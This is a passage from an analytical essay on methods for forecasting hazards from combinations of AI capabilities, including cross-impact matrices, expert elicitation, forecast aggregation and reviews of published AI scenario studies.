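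Testing pairs worked less well for some software that controls machines. Kuhn and colleagues cite tests of a program that planned operations aboard NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human intervention. Testing all pairs of input values found more than 80% of the bugs that affected whether the planner reached a correct plan, but only about half of those in its engine and interfaces. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) reports that, in train-control software with planted faults, tests of all pairs found 52% of the faults on average, tests of all triples 57%, and tests of all four-way combinations 60%. Planted faults may differ from those programmers make by accident. But Kuhn and colleagues had already warned that this kind of testing might work less well when failures depend on a sequence of events. Attacks by AI agents also unfold in sequence,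 so the train software may be a better guide to them than the medical devices.

Even these results are too favourable to pair judgments. A software test sets every input to some value, so a test designed to cover pairs can trigger a three-way failure by luck, but an expert who rates one pair at a time never considers a whole configuration. Judging whole configurations may be a better use of the panel's time. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes 13 tests that cover every three-way setting of ten two-valued inputs, which have 1,024 combinations in all. A panel could judge 13 configurations of ten capabilities chosen in the same way, and would see every trio present together at least once.

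It is less clear whether the typical number of conditions carries over from software to AI. According to a tutorial by SBA Research (2019), the number of conditions needed to trigger a failure in untested software is distributed much like the number of conditions in the code's branching statements. An AI model acquires its capabilities through training, so there is no comparable code to count. Testing and use remove the simple faults first, according to the same tutorial, leaving a larger share of complicated ones. Something similar could happen with AI if developers test one capability at a time and fix what they find. But Kuhn and colleagues found no clear sign of this even in software. Failures in products already in use were no harder to trigger than failures in systems still under development.

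A single condition can also be enough to cause a severe failure. Kuhn and colleagues note that the Ariane 5 rocket disaster required only a higher horizontal velocity than that of the previous model. Searching for combination hazards is therefore no reason to neglect dangers from a single capability.

### What pairs of antibiotics predict

Antibiotics allow a more direct test, because researchers can measure every drug alone, in pairs and in larger groups. Wood, Nishida and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism-Independent Method for Predicting Response to Multidrug Combinations in Bacteria*, expressed the growth of bacteria as a share of their growth without drugs. They used maximum entropy to predict growth with three drugs from the single drugs and pairs, and found that a simple formula gives the same predictions:

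g(ABC) = g(A)g(BC) + g(B)g(AC) + g(C)g(AB) − 2g(A)g(B)g(C)

In one case, the gut bacterium *E. coli* grew at 0.58 of its normal rate with chloramphenicol, 0.47 with ofloxacin and 0.39 with trimethoprim. If the drugs did not interact, chloramphenicol and ofloxacin together would give 0.58 × 0.47 = 0.27. The measured rate was 0.53, so the two drugs partly cancelled each other's effects. Ofloxacin and trimethoprim strengthened each other's effects and stopped growth almost completely, while chloramphenicol and trimethoprim together gave 0.16. From these rates, the formula predicts about 0.07 for all three drugs, but the measured rate was 0.11.

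Across Wood and colleagues' main experiments with three and four drugs, predictions from pairs accounted for 90% of the variation in growth, while predictions that ignored interactions accounted for 33%. In another survey of 93 three-drug combinations, the figures were 95% and 29%. They estimated that only about 3% of the information about how the drugs interacted came from pure three-drug effects.

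Katzir, Cokol and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of ultra-high-order antibiotic combinations based on pairwise interactions*, extended the test to ten antibiotics. They measured all 45 pairs and used a model in which each drug changes the effective dose of the others. The model predicted growth well for the 115 combinations of three to ten drugs they tested, with no statistically significant deviations. However, they tested only about an eighth of the 968 possible combinations of three or more drugs.

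Tekin, White and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence and patterns of higher-order drug interactions in Escherichia coli*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested eight antibiotics at three low doses each, in 251 combinations of two drugs, 1,512 of three, 5,670 of four and 13,608 of five. "Emergent" effects, which remain after subtracting everything the smaller combinations explain, became more common as the number of drugs increased.

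Both groups use Wood's formula. Tekin and colleagues define a three-drug emergent effect as the difference between measured growth and the formula's prediction. They rescaled each difference and counted those above a cutoff, whereas Wood and colleagues assessed how well the predictions fitted overall. A difference that is small in absolute terms can pass the cutoff after rescaling yet barely affect the overall fit. The doses also differed. Tekin and colleagues chose doses that slowed growth by only 1% to 10% when a drug acted alone, while the three drugs in Wood's example each cut it by about half. Katzir and colleagues add that the number of emergent effects depends on which model the researcher uses as a baseline.

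Many of the surprises made the drugs weaker than expected from the smaller combinations. Beppler and colleagues (2017), in *When more is less*, tested 14 antibiotics on three strains of bacteria and looked for cases in which adding a drug let the bacteria grow faster. This happened in 17% of three-drug combinations but 5% of pairs. Tekin and colleagues likewise found that emergent effects shifted towards weakening as they added drugs. The biology of antibiotics gives no reason to expect the same of AI capabilities, but if it were true of them, forecasts from pairs would more often overstate a danger than miss one.

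The drug results apply best to capabilities that do some harm alone and amplify one another, as autonomy can amplify cyber skill. They apply poorly to a hazard that requires every capability. We can apply Wood's formula to the attack example by replacing growth with the chance of avoiding an attack, divided by that chance when no capabilities are present. Each single capability and each pair then scores 1, so the formula gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1, which means no added risk. The correct figure is 0.80 / 0.99, or about 0.81. Wood and colleagues describe a similar exception. If one drug were an enzyme that needed two other substances to work, measurements of pairs would not predict the effect of all three together. They found no such case in their experiments, but most of the substances they tested slow bacterial growth on their own.

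Researchers measured the drug pairs in the laboratory, but a panel forecasting AI hazards has to estimate how pairs of capabilities interact. The good predictions from drug pairs therefore show how useful accurate pair data can be when three-way effects are small. Errors in a panel's estimates will make its predictions less accurate.

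## How the judgments are obtained from experts

Every number in a cross-impact or CIB matrix comes from experts' answers to a question, so it depends on how the analyst words the question, chooses the experts, and handles differences between their answers.

### One cell, from question to score

In *Using cause-effect graphs to elicit expert knowledge for cross-impact balance analysis* (2021), Stankov, Useche and colleagues describe how they filled a CIB matrix about food, transport and health in Latin American cities. The matrix had eleven descriptors, such as car use and physical activity, each with the states low and high.

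In the standard CIB question for a single cell, the expert supposes that they know only one thing about the system, for example that car use is high. They then judge whether the direct influence of car use suggests that physical activity is low or not low, on a scale from −2 (strongly restricting) to +2 (strongly promoting). The score covers only direct influence because the computer works out indirect effects later, and including them in the score would count them twice.

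Stankov and colleagues thought that repeating this question many times would exhaust people, so they used a two-step interview. The interviewer first asked whether one descriptor directly influenced the other. If the expert said no, every score for that pair was zero. Otherwise, the expert picked the graph that best showed how the second descriptor changed as the first one rose. The interviewer read the choice back in words, and the expert could change it. The researchers then converted the graph into scores with a fixed table. They also encouraged experts to explain their choices aloud, so later readers can check the reasoning. Their article does not explain how they combined the answers of experts who chose different graphs.

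Eleven descriptors make 110 ordered pairs. One graph covers both states of the influencing descriptor, so an expert chooses at most 110 graphs instead of giving 220 ratings. The graphs also discourage experts from assuming that the two states have equal and opposite effects. For example, an expert who rates high car use +2 for promoting low physical activity may automatically rate low car use −2, even though its effect may be weaker or stronger.

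In the earlier CIB example, that shortcut would change the forecast. The expert scored the effect of high autonomy on strong safeguards as +2 and the effect of low autonomy as −1. If the expert had instead reversed the sign of the first score and written −2 for the second, the list of consistent configurations would stay the same, but succession would change if we again assume that cyber skill cannot fall. With −1, succession passes through the dangerous configuration once and then stops at low autonomy, high cyber skill and strong safeguards. With −2, developers relax the safeguards as soon as autonomy is low, autonomy rises again, and the dangerous configuration returns in every cycle.

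### Workshops, interviews, questionnaires and Delphi

In a workshop, the group argues about each cell until it agrees on a score. This is a good way to discover that people are using a word differently, but a confident or senior member can sway the others, and the agreed score does not show any remaining doubts. Interviews avoid the group pressure and let the interviewer catch misunderstandings, but they take much more staff time. Questionnaires reach the most people for the least money, but nobody is there to notice when a respondent misreads a question, for example by taking "if autonomy arrives" to mean "because autonomy arrived".

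Interviews can also help to choose the questions. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). The institute wanted to find events that would be especially informative about the risk of human extinction from AI. An analyst could use similar interviews to decide which groups of three capabilities to ask about separately.

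Delphi keeps answers anonymous but shows everyone the group's answers and reasons before the next round, so people can learn from an argument without knowing how prominent its author is. Gordon mentions a July 1990 experiment that combined Delphi with cross-impact analysis in one computer program. Panellists from Geneva and Frankfurt used it to estimate the future business environment of the European car industry, and quickly came to understand some of the important issues. Delphi's main drawback is that each round adds work, and filling in a cross-impact matrix already takes a long time.

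An analyst can also skip the panel and score each cell from published research, so that anyone can check where a score came from. However, there is little research on future combinations of AI capabilities, and the lack of a study isn't evidence that there is no effect. Cells without evidence should therefore stay blank rather than be scored zero.

A sensible approach for a hazard search is to collect each expert's answers individually, then have the experts discuss only the cells where their answers differ widely. The analyst should keep the first answers, since the discussion may lead some experts to abandon correct ones.

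### Does the initial probability already include the other events?

Gordon distinguishes an event's initial probability judged in isolation from one that takes the other events into account. The two are easy to confuse, and confusing them can greatly change a forecast.

Suppose an expert gives a severe cyberattack a 1% chance within a year, high cyber skill a 40% chance, and the attack a 20% chance if high cyber skill arrives. If the 1% assumes that high cyber skill does not arrive, the overall chance of the attack is 0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 20% = 8.6%. If the 1% already accounts for the possibility that it arrives, the three figures are inconsistent, because the attack's probability given high cyber skill could be at most 0.01 / 0.40 = 2.5%.

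An analyst who assumes the second meaning will ask the expert either to raise the 1% to at least 8% or to cut the 20% to 2.5%. If the expert had been using the first meaning, cutting the 20% would remove most of the danger from the forecast because of a misunderstanding about wording.

The effect is smaller in the earlier matrix for autonomy, cyber skill and persuasion, where the initial probabilities are 50%, 40% and 10%. If these probabilities assume that the other events do not occur, the simulation raises them to about 56%, 46% and 11%, and the chance that none of the events occurs falls from 37% to 27%. The chance that all three occur stays at 4.2%, because a play in which every event occurs applies only the effects of events occurring, and these are the same under both meanings.

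The analyst can easily prevent the ambiguity by asking for the chance of an attack "taking into account everything else that may happen", and then asking for it both with and without high cyber skill. The analyst can then check the three answers against one another. Gordon also warns that some applications of the method assume that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than ordinary ones, and that "this is unproved".

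### Errors that invent a hazard and errors that hide one

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that US-Soviet relations would be suspended that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, since they include it, but the second group gave a higher estimate because the invasion gave them a reason to imagine the suspension.

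People sometimes judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone, an error Tversky and Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy. A panel is most likely to make this error when it rates whole configurations. For example, a detailed story about an autonomous system that hacks a bank and deceives its staff may seem more likely than a successful attack on a bank by any method. The panel may therefore report a combination hazard that doesn't exist or exaggerate one that does. As a check, the panel can first estimate the probability of the broad event, which sets an upper limit for every specific version of it.

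Another of their experiments points to the opposite danger. They asked 165 people which was more probable: that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does, or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. The two are equally probable if blue eyes are equally common in both generations. Only 75 people said so, while 69 thought the first was more probable and 21 the second. People seem to find it easier to reason from cause to effect than from effect to cause, and they mistake that ease for a higher probability.

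An expert who thinks only about whether one capability causes another may overlook that one large training run can improve several at once. In an extreme case, a training run has a 20% chance of producing autonomy, cyber skill and persuasion together, and otherwise none of them arrives. The chance of all three is then 20%, but an expert who sees no causal links and treats the capabilities as independent would get 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%.

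In 1983, Herbert Moskowitz and Rakesh Sarin studied how to make people's conditional probabilities more consistent. One rule is that if A is more probable than B, then A given B must be more probable than B given A. People can break this rule without noticing when the two questions are far apart in a questionnaire. It helps to ask about both events in one table covering 100 possible futures.

| | Cyber skill arrives | Cyber skill does not arrive | Total |
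|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion arrives | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Persuasion does not arrive | 35 | 55 | 90 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Once the totals are fixed, the expert only has to supply the 5 in the first cell. The probability of persuasion given cyber skill is then 5 out of 40, or 12.5%, and the probability of cyber skill given persuasion is 5 out of 10, or 50%. Because both are calculated from the same cell, the expert can't give contradictory answers for them. The table also doesn't specify causes, so the expert can more easily take a shared training run into account.

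Judging 110 pairs at two minutes each takes 3 hours and 40 minutes, and tired experts are more likely to miss a hazard than to report a false one. Their easiest answer is "no influence", which ends the question at once in an interview like that of Stankov and colleagues. The analyst can shuffle the cells so that the same ones do not always come last, and can repeat a few to see whether the answers change. Dividing the matrix among several experts also helps, but someone must then be responsible for the cells that span two fields, such as the influence of persuasion on cyber skill.

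### What averaging removes

Combining answers usually makes ordinary forecasts more accurate. In a 2022 tournament about threats to humanity, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* But the median can hide a warning. If seven experts put the risk from a combination of capabilities at 1% and three put it at 20%, the median is 1%. The three may know of a way to carry out an attack that the others have not considered, so people searching for hazards should ask for their reasons before combining the answers.

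The analyst should run a separate matrix for each expert and combine only the results, because averaging the experts' inputs first can change the result. Suppose one expert expects rapid progress and gives each of three capabilities a 90% chance, while another expects slow progress and gives each a 10% chance. Both treat the capabilities as independent. The chance of all three is 72.9% for the first expert and 0.1% for the second, an average of 36.5%. If the analyst averages the inputs first, each capability gets 50% and the chance of all three falls to 12.5%. Averaging cell by cell discards the information that an expert who gives one capability a high probability tends to give the others high probabilities too.

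Disagreement can contain information that no single expert has. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) gives an example with two forecasters who predict the same daily event over a long period. In the first third of the period, forecaster A says 1/3 and forecaster B says 2/3. In the middle third both say 1/3, and in the last third A says 2/3 and B says 1/3. Both are well calibrated, so for each of them the event happens on a third of the days when they say 1/3 and on two thirds of the days when they say 2/3. Together, these rates imply that the event happens on two thirds of the days when the forecasters disagree and never happens when they agree.

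These facts are enough to work out the true rates. The second forecaster says 2/3 only in the first third, so the event must happen on two thirds of those days. The first forecaster says 1/3 throughout the first two thirds, so the event can never happen in the middle third, because the rate over both thirds would then exceed 1/3. In the last third, it happens on two thirds of the days. The true rates are therefore 2/3, 0 and 2/3, but averaging the two forecasts would give 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. A panel on AI hazards will never have enough repeated events to learn such a pattern, but it can publish the individual answers.

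### Conditional questions about AI

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked how certain AI capabilities would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 27 of whom knew both fields, and 22 superforecasters. The study resembles one column of a cross-impact matrix because it pairs thirteen capability scenarios with one harm.

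Forecasters can answer questions with several conditions at once. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists in a test of laboratory troubleshooting. If AI helped half of non-experts to do certain dangerous laboratory work, the median forecast was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting round their models' restrictions and suppliers of genetic material had to screen their customers and orders.

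If the 0.3% already allowed for the chance that AI would pass the troubleshooting test, that chance could be at most 0.3 / 1.5 = 20%. This is only a rough check, since group medians need not follow the probability rules that apply to one person's answers. Most participants did not expect AI to pass before 2030, so the figures are consistent. But the institute and the research organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' conditional answer then implied a risk near 1.5%.

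A later panel answered differently. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 77 forecasters after o3 had reached this level, and their median probability for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. These were different people, and some may not have known about the test result. But forecasters asked to imagine an AI system that matches top virologists may also treat the match as evidence that the system is far better at everything else, and not only as a cause of risk. The real system passed the test without all those other abilities, so passing was a weaker sign of risk than it had seemed.

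To isolate the effect of a combination, the question has to name each capability and hold the rest fixed. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) comes close, with a scenario in which AI helps with both laboratory skills and planning an attack. Six subject experts and five superforecasters estimated the annual risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. Their median estimate was 0.1% without these capabilities and 0.6% with both. Calculating the interaction would also require estimates of the risk with each capability alone.

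In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) bundled many more capabilities into their slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, which each cover research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. They told respondents that progress might be fast in some areas and slow in others, but asked them to choose the scenario that fitted best overall. Using a single overall scenario is reasonable for forecasting economic growth, but for combination hazards it would leave out uneven profiles, such as a model with excellent cyber skill and poor robotics.

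They also checked whether each person's conditional forecasts were consistent with their unconditional ones, and let people revise answers that were not. The revisions changed the combined forecasts only slightly. Experts disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would arrive. If the same is true of hazards, a panel should spend most of its time on the effects of a combination rather than on arrival dates. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted completed the survey. It took respondents eight hours on average, and experts were paid $100 an hour, so a full cross-impact matrix prepared with similar care would be expensive.

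Even in a carefully designed survey, the wording of a question can make the answers easy to misinterpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asked what percentage of panellists would later choose slow, moderate or rapid as the best description of AI progress by 2030. *Introducing LEAP* at first presented the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios, and the institute revised it after readers objected. These can differ because somebody who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid.

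Many conditional forecasts can never be checked because the condition never occurs. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) adds that a forecast can influence which conditions occur. If a panel warns that a combination of capabilities would be disastrous and developers avoid it, nobody will learn whether the panel was right.

### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

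The 2022 tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions now have known answers. On four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the probability of this happening by then at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%.

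Forecasters have since raised their expectations, but AI still moved faster than they expected in spring 2026. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists predicted the length of software task that the best AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

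Forecasts of what AI would help people do erred in the opposite direction. Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict the results of a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Some novices had only the internet, while others could also use mid-2025 large language models (AI systems trained on text).

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
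|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so the trial is weak evidence of what AI can do for novices now. It suggests that knowing a field well does not guarantee good forecasts about it, although the comparison between groups included only 17 virologists.

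In a cross-impact matrix, these two errors would make the initial probabilities of the capabilities too low and the conditional probabilities of harm too high. The errors might partly cancel out in the estimate of overall risk, but an analyst cannot count on that. It would be better to correct the estimated arrival dates with recent benchmark results and the estimated effects with trials.

Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's result and seeing one another's predictions. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their estimates also moved closer together, but because they received both kinds of information at once, it is unclear from the survey how much of this shift came from the trial's result and how much from seeing the other predictions.

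### A Delphi study of 24 separate risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk in their own area, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. In the second and third rounds, experts saw charts of the group's answers, read anonymous reasons for them, and could revise their own.

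Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average chance of catastrophe of at least 10% if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective measures, both fell to about 12%, but every risk stayed at 5% or more. The experts disagreed widely, most of all about the probability of catastrophe. They had also chosen their own areas of expertise, and people may specialise in a risk because it worries them.

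The experts in the study judged each risk separately, not jointly. Saeri and colleagues state that the probability of at least one catastrophe "was not assessed" and that catastrophes are probably correlated. The separate figures barely constrain this probability. If the catastrophes all tended to happen together, it could be as low as 21.5%. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%. The chance that dangerous capabilities and weapons both lead to catastrophe could be anything from zero to 21%.

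One of the 24 categories, "Dangerous capabilities", groups several capabilities, including deception, persuasion, cyber-offence and self-proliferation. But an expert could have been thinking of any one of them or all of them at once, so the 21.5% figure doesn't measure how they interact. Asking how each of the 24 risks would affect each of the others would take 552 more questions, too many for a study whose designers were already worried about overburdening the experts. Asking only how the five most severe risks would affect each other would take 20.

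### Language models as judges

A language model could answer the thousands of questions about triples that no human panel would finish. AI systems have also become very good at ordinary forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that one AI system now ranks above superforecasters on questions from prediction markets. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but not by a statistically significant margin.

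Filling in a cross-impact matrix means judging how one event would affect another, which requires a different skill from answering ordinary forecasting questions. After conversations with people at the institute, Alexander (2026) put conditional forecasts first on a list of remaining challenges in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. It is not yet clear how far success on ordinary questions carries over to conditional ones.

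*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures the incoherence of a model's probabilities by how much money someone could make from bets that exploit their contradictions. For questions about a stock, showing one OpenAI model all the events together removed most of the incoherence, while averaging repeated answers helped only a little. Adding the stock's identity, a news headline or an irrelevant remark, such as one about the user's optimistic mood, could increase incoherence. An analyst should therefore show a model the whole list of events instead of asking about one cell at a time, although the answers can be coherent and still wrong. The analyst should also vary the wording to see which answers change.

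Models learn from much of the same text and may share the same mistakes, so many models cannot be treated as many independent experts. Adding weaker models can also worsen the results. In Wilson's comparison, the ten best AI systems trailed the professionals by 0.26 points per question, but a team of all 274 systems trailed by 12.08.

Before relying on a model, an analyst could have it fill in a matrix that experts have already completed, without showing it their scores. The analyst should then count how many of the experts' strong influences the model finds and check whether it gets their direction right. Overall agreement is a poor measure because, if the experts scored 80% of the cells as zero, a model that scored every cell as zero would match them on 80% of the matrix without finding any interactions. Where the model reports a strong influence that the experts scored as zero, the experts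 should review its reasoning, since it may have found something they missed.

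## What the methods have been used for in AI

Forecasters have used these methods mostly to describe how fast AI will advance, who will control it and whether countries will cooperate. They have usually treated capability as one or two broad factors, so their results cannot show the combined effects of autonomy, cyber skill and persuasion.

### A survey about 15 million futures

The main published attempt is *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), by three researchers at the US National Intelligence University. It describes the future of AI with 14 descriptors, called dimensions in the paper. Each has three or four states, which makes 15,116,544 configurations. The paper gives the total number of states across the descriptors as 47, but its table of results lists 46, and its multiplication uses four descriptors with four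 states and ten with three, which also makes 46.

Only one of the 14 descriptors covers what AI systems can do. Its four states are systems little better than those of 2022, moderately more general systems, an "ecology" of many interacting systems, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches humans in every field. The other 13 cover topics such as the speed of progress, the region and type of developer, competition between countries, and international governance. Cyberattacks appear only within a state called "misuse", and deception appears only in the definition of power-seeking AI.

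Kilian and colleagues invited AI researchers, company safety teams, risk analysts and members of online forums to rate each state. They received 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact (the effect on society and security). On a scale from 0 to 1, respondents gave the highest impact ratings to a sudden leap from human-level AI to superintelligence (0.88), an arms race between countries (0.86) and power-seeking AI (0.84). They thought it most likely that the first advanced system would come from the US or Europe (0.78).

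### Averages in place of judgments about pairs

The survey has a decisive weakness for studying combinations, because respondents did not rate pairs. Kilian and colleagues told them to judge each state independently, then averaged the values to get one for each pair. For example, AGI had an impact of 0.74 and a moderately fast, competitive transition had 0.50, so the pair received about 0.6.

Averaging the impacts of two states cannot identify a combination hazard, which does much more harm than its parts, because an average never exceeds the larger of the two numbers. Two states with an impact of 0.2 each receive 0.2 as a pair, even if they would be catastrophic together.

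Averaging also fails for likelihood. AGI was rated 0.51 and the competitive transition 0.55, so the pair received the average, 0.53. If these ratings were probabilities, the pair could not be more likely than AGI alone. They are not strict probabilities, though, since the ratings for the four capability states add up to 2.06.

Rating 46 states for likelihood and impact takes 92 answers, while comparing every two states from different descriptors would have meant asking about 981 pairs. But the researchers could have divided the pairs among the 79 respondents, so that each person answered for at most 13.

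Kilian and colleagues report that they removed inconsistent pairs of states, as in an ordinary consistency analysis, and kept 1,120, but only 981 pairs were available. Their appendix defines three additional superintelligence scenarios, and treating these as a fifteenth descriptor would give 1,119 pairs. If that explains the figure, the consistency step removed almost no pairs except those within the same descriptor.

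A clustering program then sorted the 1,120 pairs, not the 15 million configurations, into four groups, each made up of pairs with similar scores. The researchers developed a scenario from each group.

| Scenario | Capability and timing | Developers and politics | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Low capability; advanced AI takes over 40 years | Individuals or small groups in the US or Europe; countries turn inward | Misuse, especially cyberattacks |
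| Accelerating Change | Moderate capability; 20–40 years | Western technology giants gain power over states | Society cannot adapt fast enough |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Many limited agents that adapt to one another; 20–40 years | A few large companies, mainly Western | Networks of agents with the wrong goals |
| Emergence | Sudden leap to superintelligence; under 20 years | A secretive project in Asia during an arms race | Power-seeking AI |

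The program grouped pairs by how similar their numbers were, whether or not the states were related. For at least eight of the 14 descriptors, Emergence contains the state with the highest impact rating. That makes it a reasonable worst case, but a forecaster could have written it from the individual ratings without analysing combinations.

### What a correlation of 0.994 means here

Kilian and colleagues also report correlations between descriptors as evidence that the descriptors depend on one another. The highest, 0.994, is between the dominant type of risk and the main technical safety problem. They averaged the ratings of all the states within each descriptor before calculating the correlations, but they do not specify whether each observation was an individual respondent or something else.

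If the correlation was computed across respondents, a high value means only that people who gave one descriptor high ratings also gave the other high ratings. Suppose three people rate the first descriptor 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the second 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The correlation is perfect, but the third person may just tend to give high ratings. Computing it across some other unit would not help, because respondents judged every state independently, and no calculation on those answers can show how they thought one state would affect another.

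Averaging within a descriptor also removes most of its meaning. International governance, for instance, can be weak, moderate or strong. Someone certain it will be weak would produce the same average likelihood as someone certain it will be strong. The reported correlation of −0.7 between capability and governance therefore does not show that more capable AI goes with weaker governance.

The study is still informative as a survey of individual developments. For example, respondents considered power-seeking AI both fairly likely (0.65) and very serious. Kilian and colleagues also conclude that rapid progress in one area can influence safety practices and competition between developers. This is plausible, but their data do not show it.

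### Advice to AI companies

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reviews methods that AI developers could borrow from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. Koessler and Schuett found more than 100 techniques and selected ten. They graded Delphi "strongly recommended" and cross-impact analysis "encouraged", the lowest of three grades. They cite the study by Kilian and colleagues as an example of cross-impact analysis, although nobody in that study estimated a conditional probability.

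Koessler and Schuett included cross-impact analysis because it combines the views of many experts and takes interactions into account. They also listed serious drawbacks: they found no empirical studies of its accuracy, the method is complicated, collecting and analysing the judgments can take several months, and the simulations concentrate on the most likely scenarios and may miss catastrophes. An analyst can largely avoid the last problem by defining the hazard first and running enough simulations, but the lack of evidence for the method's accuracy and the effort required are good reasons for a low grade.

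They encourage companies to use the method before especially important decisions, such as releasing a new model. A company could start with its own staff and existing software, then bring in outside experts if the first attempt is useful. They also advise asking for probabilities instead of scores from −3 to 3, so that a company could calculate the expected harm of a combination.

They suggest using a matrix to study competition between companies, by estimating how one company's release of a model would affect rivals' releases, funding rounds and the founding of new companies. For dangerous capabilities that depend on one another, they propose causal mapping, in which a group draws arrows between events to show what influences what. The map could show which capabilities help others develop, and so which to test first. They grade the technique "recommended" and consider it relatively simple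 and quick.

Koessler and Schuett cite a 2021 causal map by Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone of milestones toward AI that could transform society. Cremer and Whittlestone identified memory as one of the capabilities that may be especially important for reaching the others. A causal map like this is closer to combination hazards than the survey of 14 descriptors, but it normally gives no probabilities. Separate arrows from three capabilities to a harm also don't show whether the harm needs all three or only one.

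### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used morphological analysis to build the scenarios in *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025). Its staff started with 25 factors and kept nine that mattered to policymakers and were as causally independent as possible. Each factor is a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations.

Two of the nine factors are capabilities. One is whether AI agents can reliably carry out common office tasks by themselves, and the other is whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. Cyberattacks, bioterrorism and political persuasion share a single factor, which is whether safeguards are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse. The factors therefore don't distinguish between futures in which the danger from AI comes only from cyberattacks, only from political persuasion, or from both.

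CFG's staff removed combinations by judging pairs and triplets of factors. Judging triplets improves on ordinary consistency analysis, but they must be judged as carefully as pairs. For example, the staff ruled out the triplet in which a developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors, a leading American developer is less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival, and there is no international safety agreement. CFG assumed that the first two could not both be true without an agreement. But under CFG's own definitions, they can both be true if the developer in front is Chinese.

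Staff also removed combinations that they considered possible but less relevant. They left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models but there is no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. That is harmless in a search for hazards, since those futures are relatively safe. Staff also excluded every future in which AI does not greatly speed up AI research and nobody knows how to keep very capable systems pursuing their developers' goals. Their reason was that misalignment would then be a less critical concern, but it could still be a serious one. This exclusion removes 128 of the 512 combinations, and in half of those, AI agents work reliably on their own.

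The four exclusions that CFG describes would leave 210 combinations. Staff grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines, based on which differences would matter to a decision-maker, and revised them after comments from a group of 20 experts. They listed the initial combinations systematically but chose the final scenarios by hand.

### The British government's scenarios

The UK's Government Office for Science used a similar procedure in 2023. With more than 70 experts, it chose five uncertainties: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. It set two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Staff compared the outcomes in pairs and removed the implausible combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative. This is a sensible way to choose scenarios for testing policies, but it discards eight plausible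 combinations without considering how dangerous they are.

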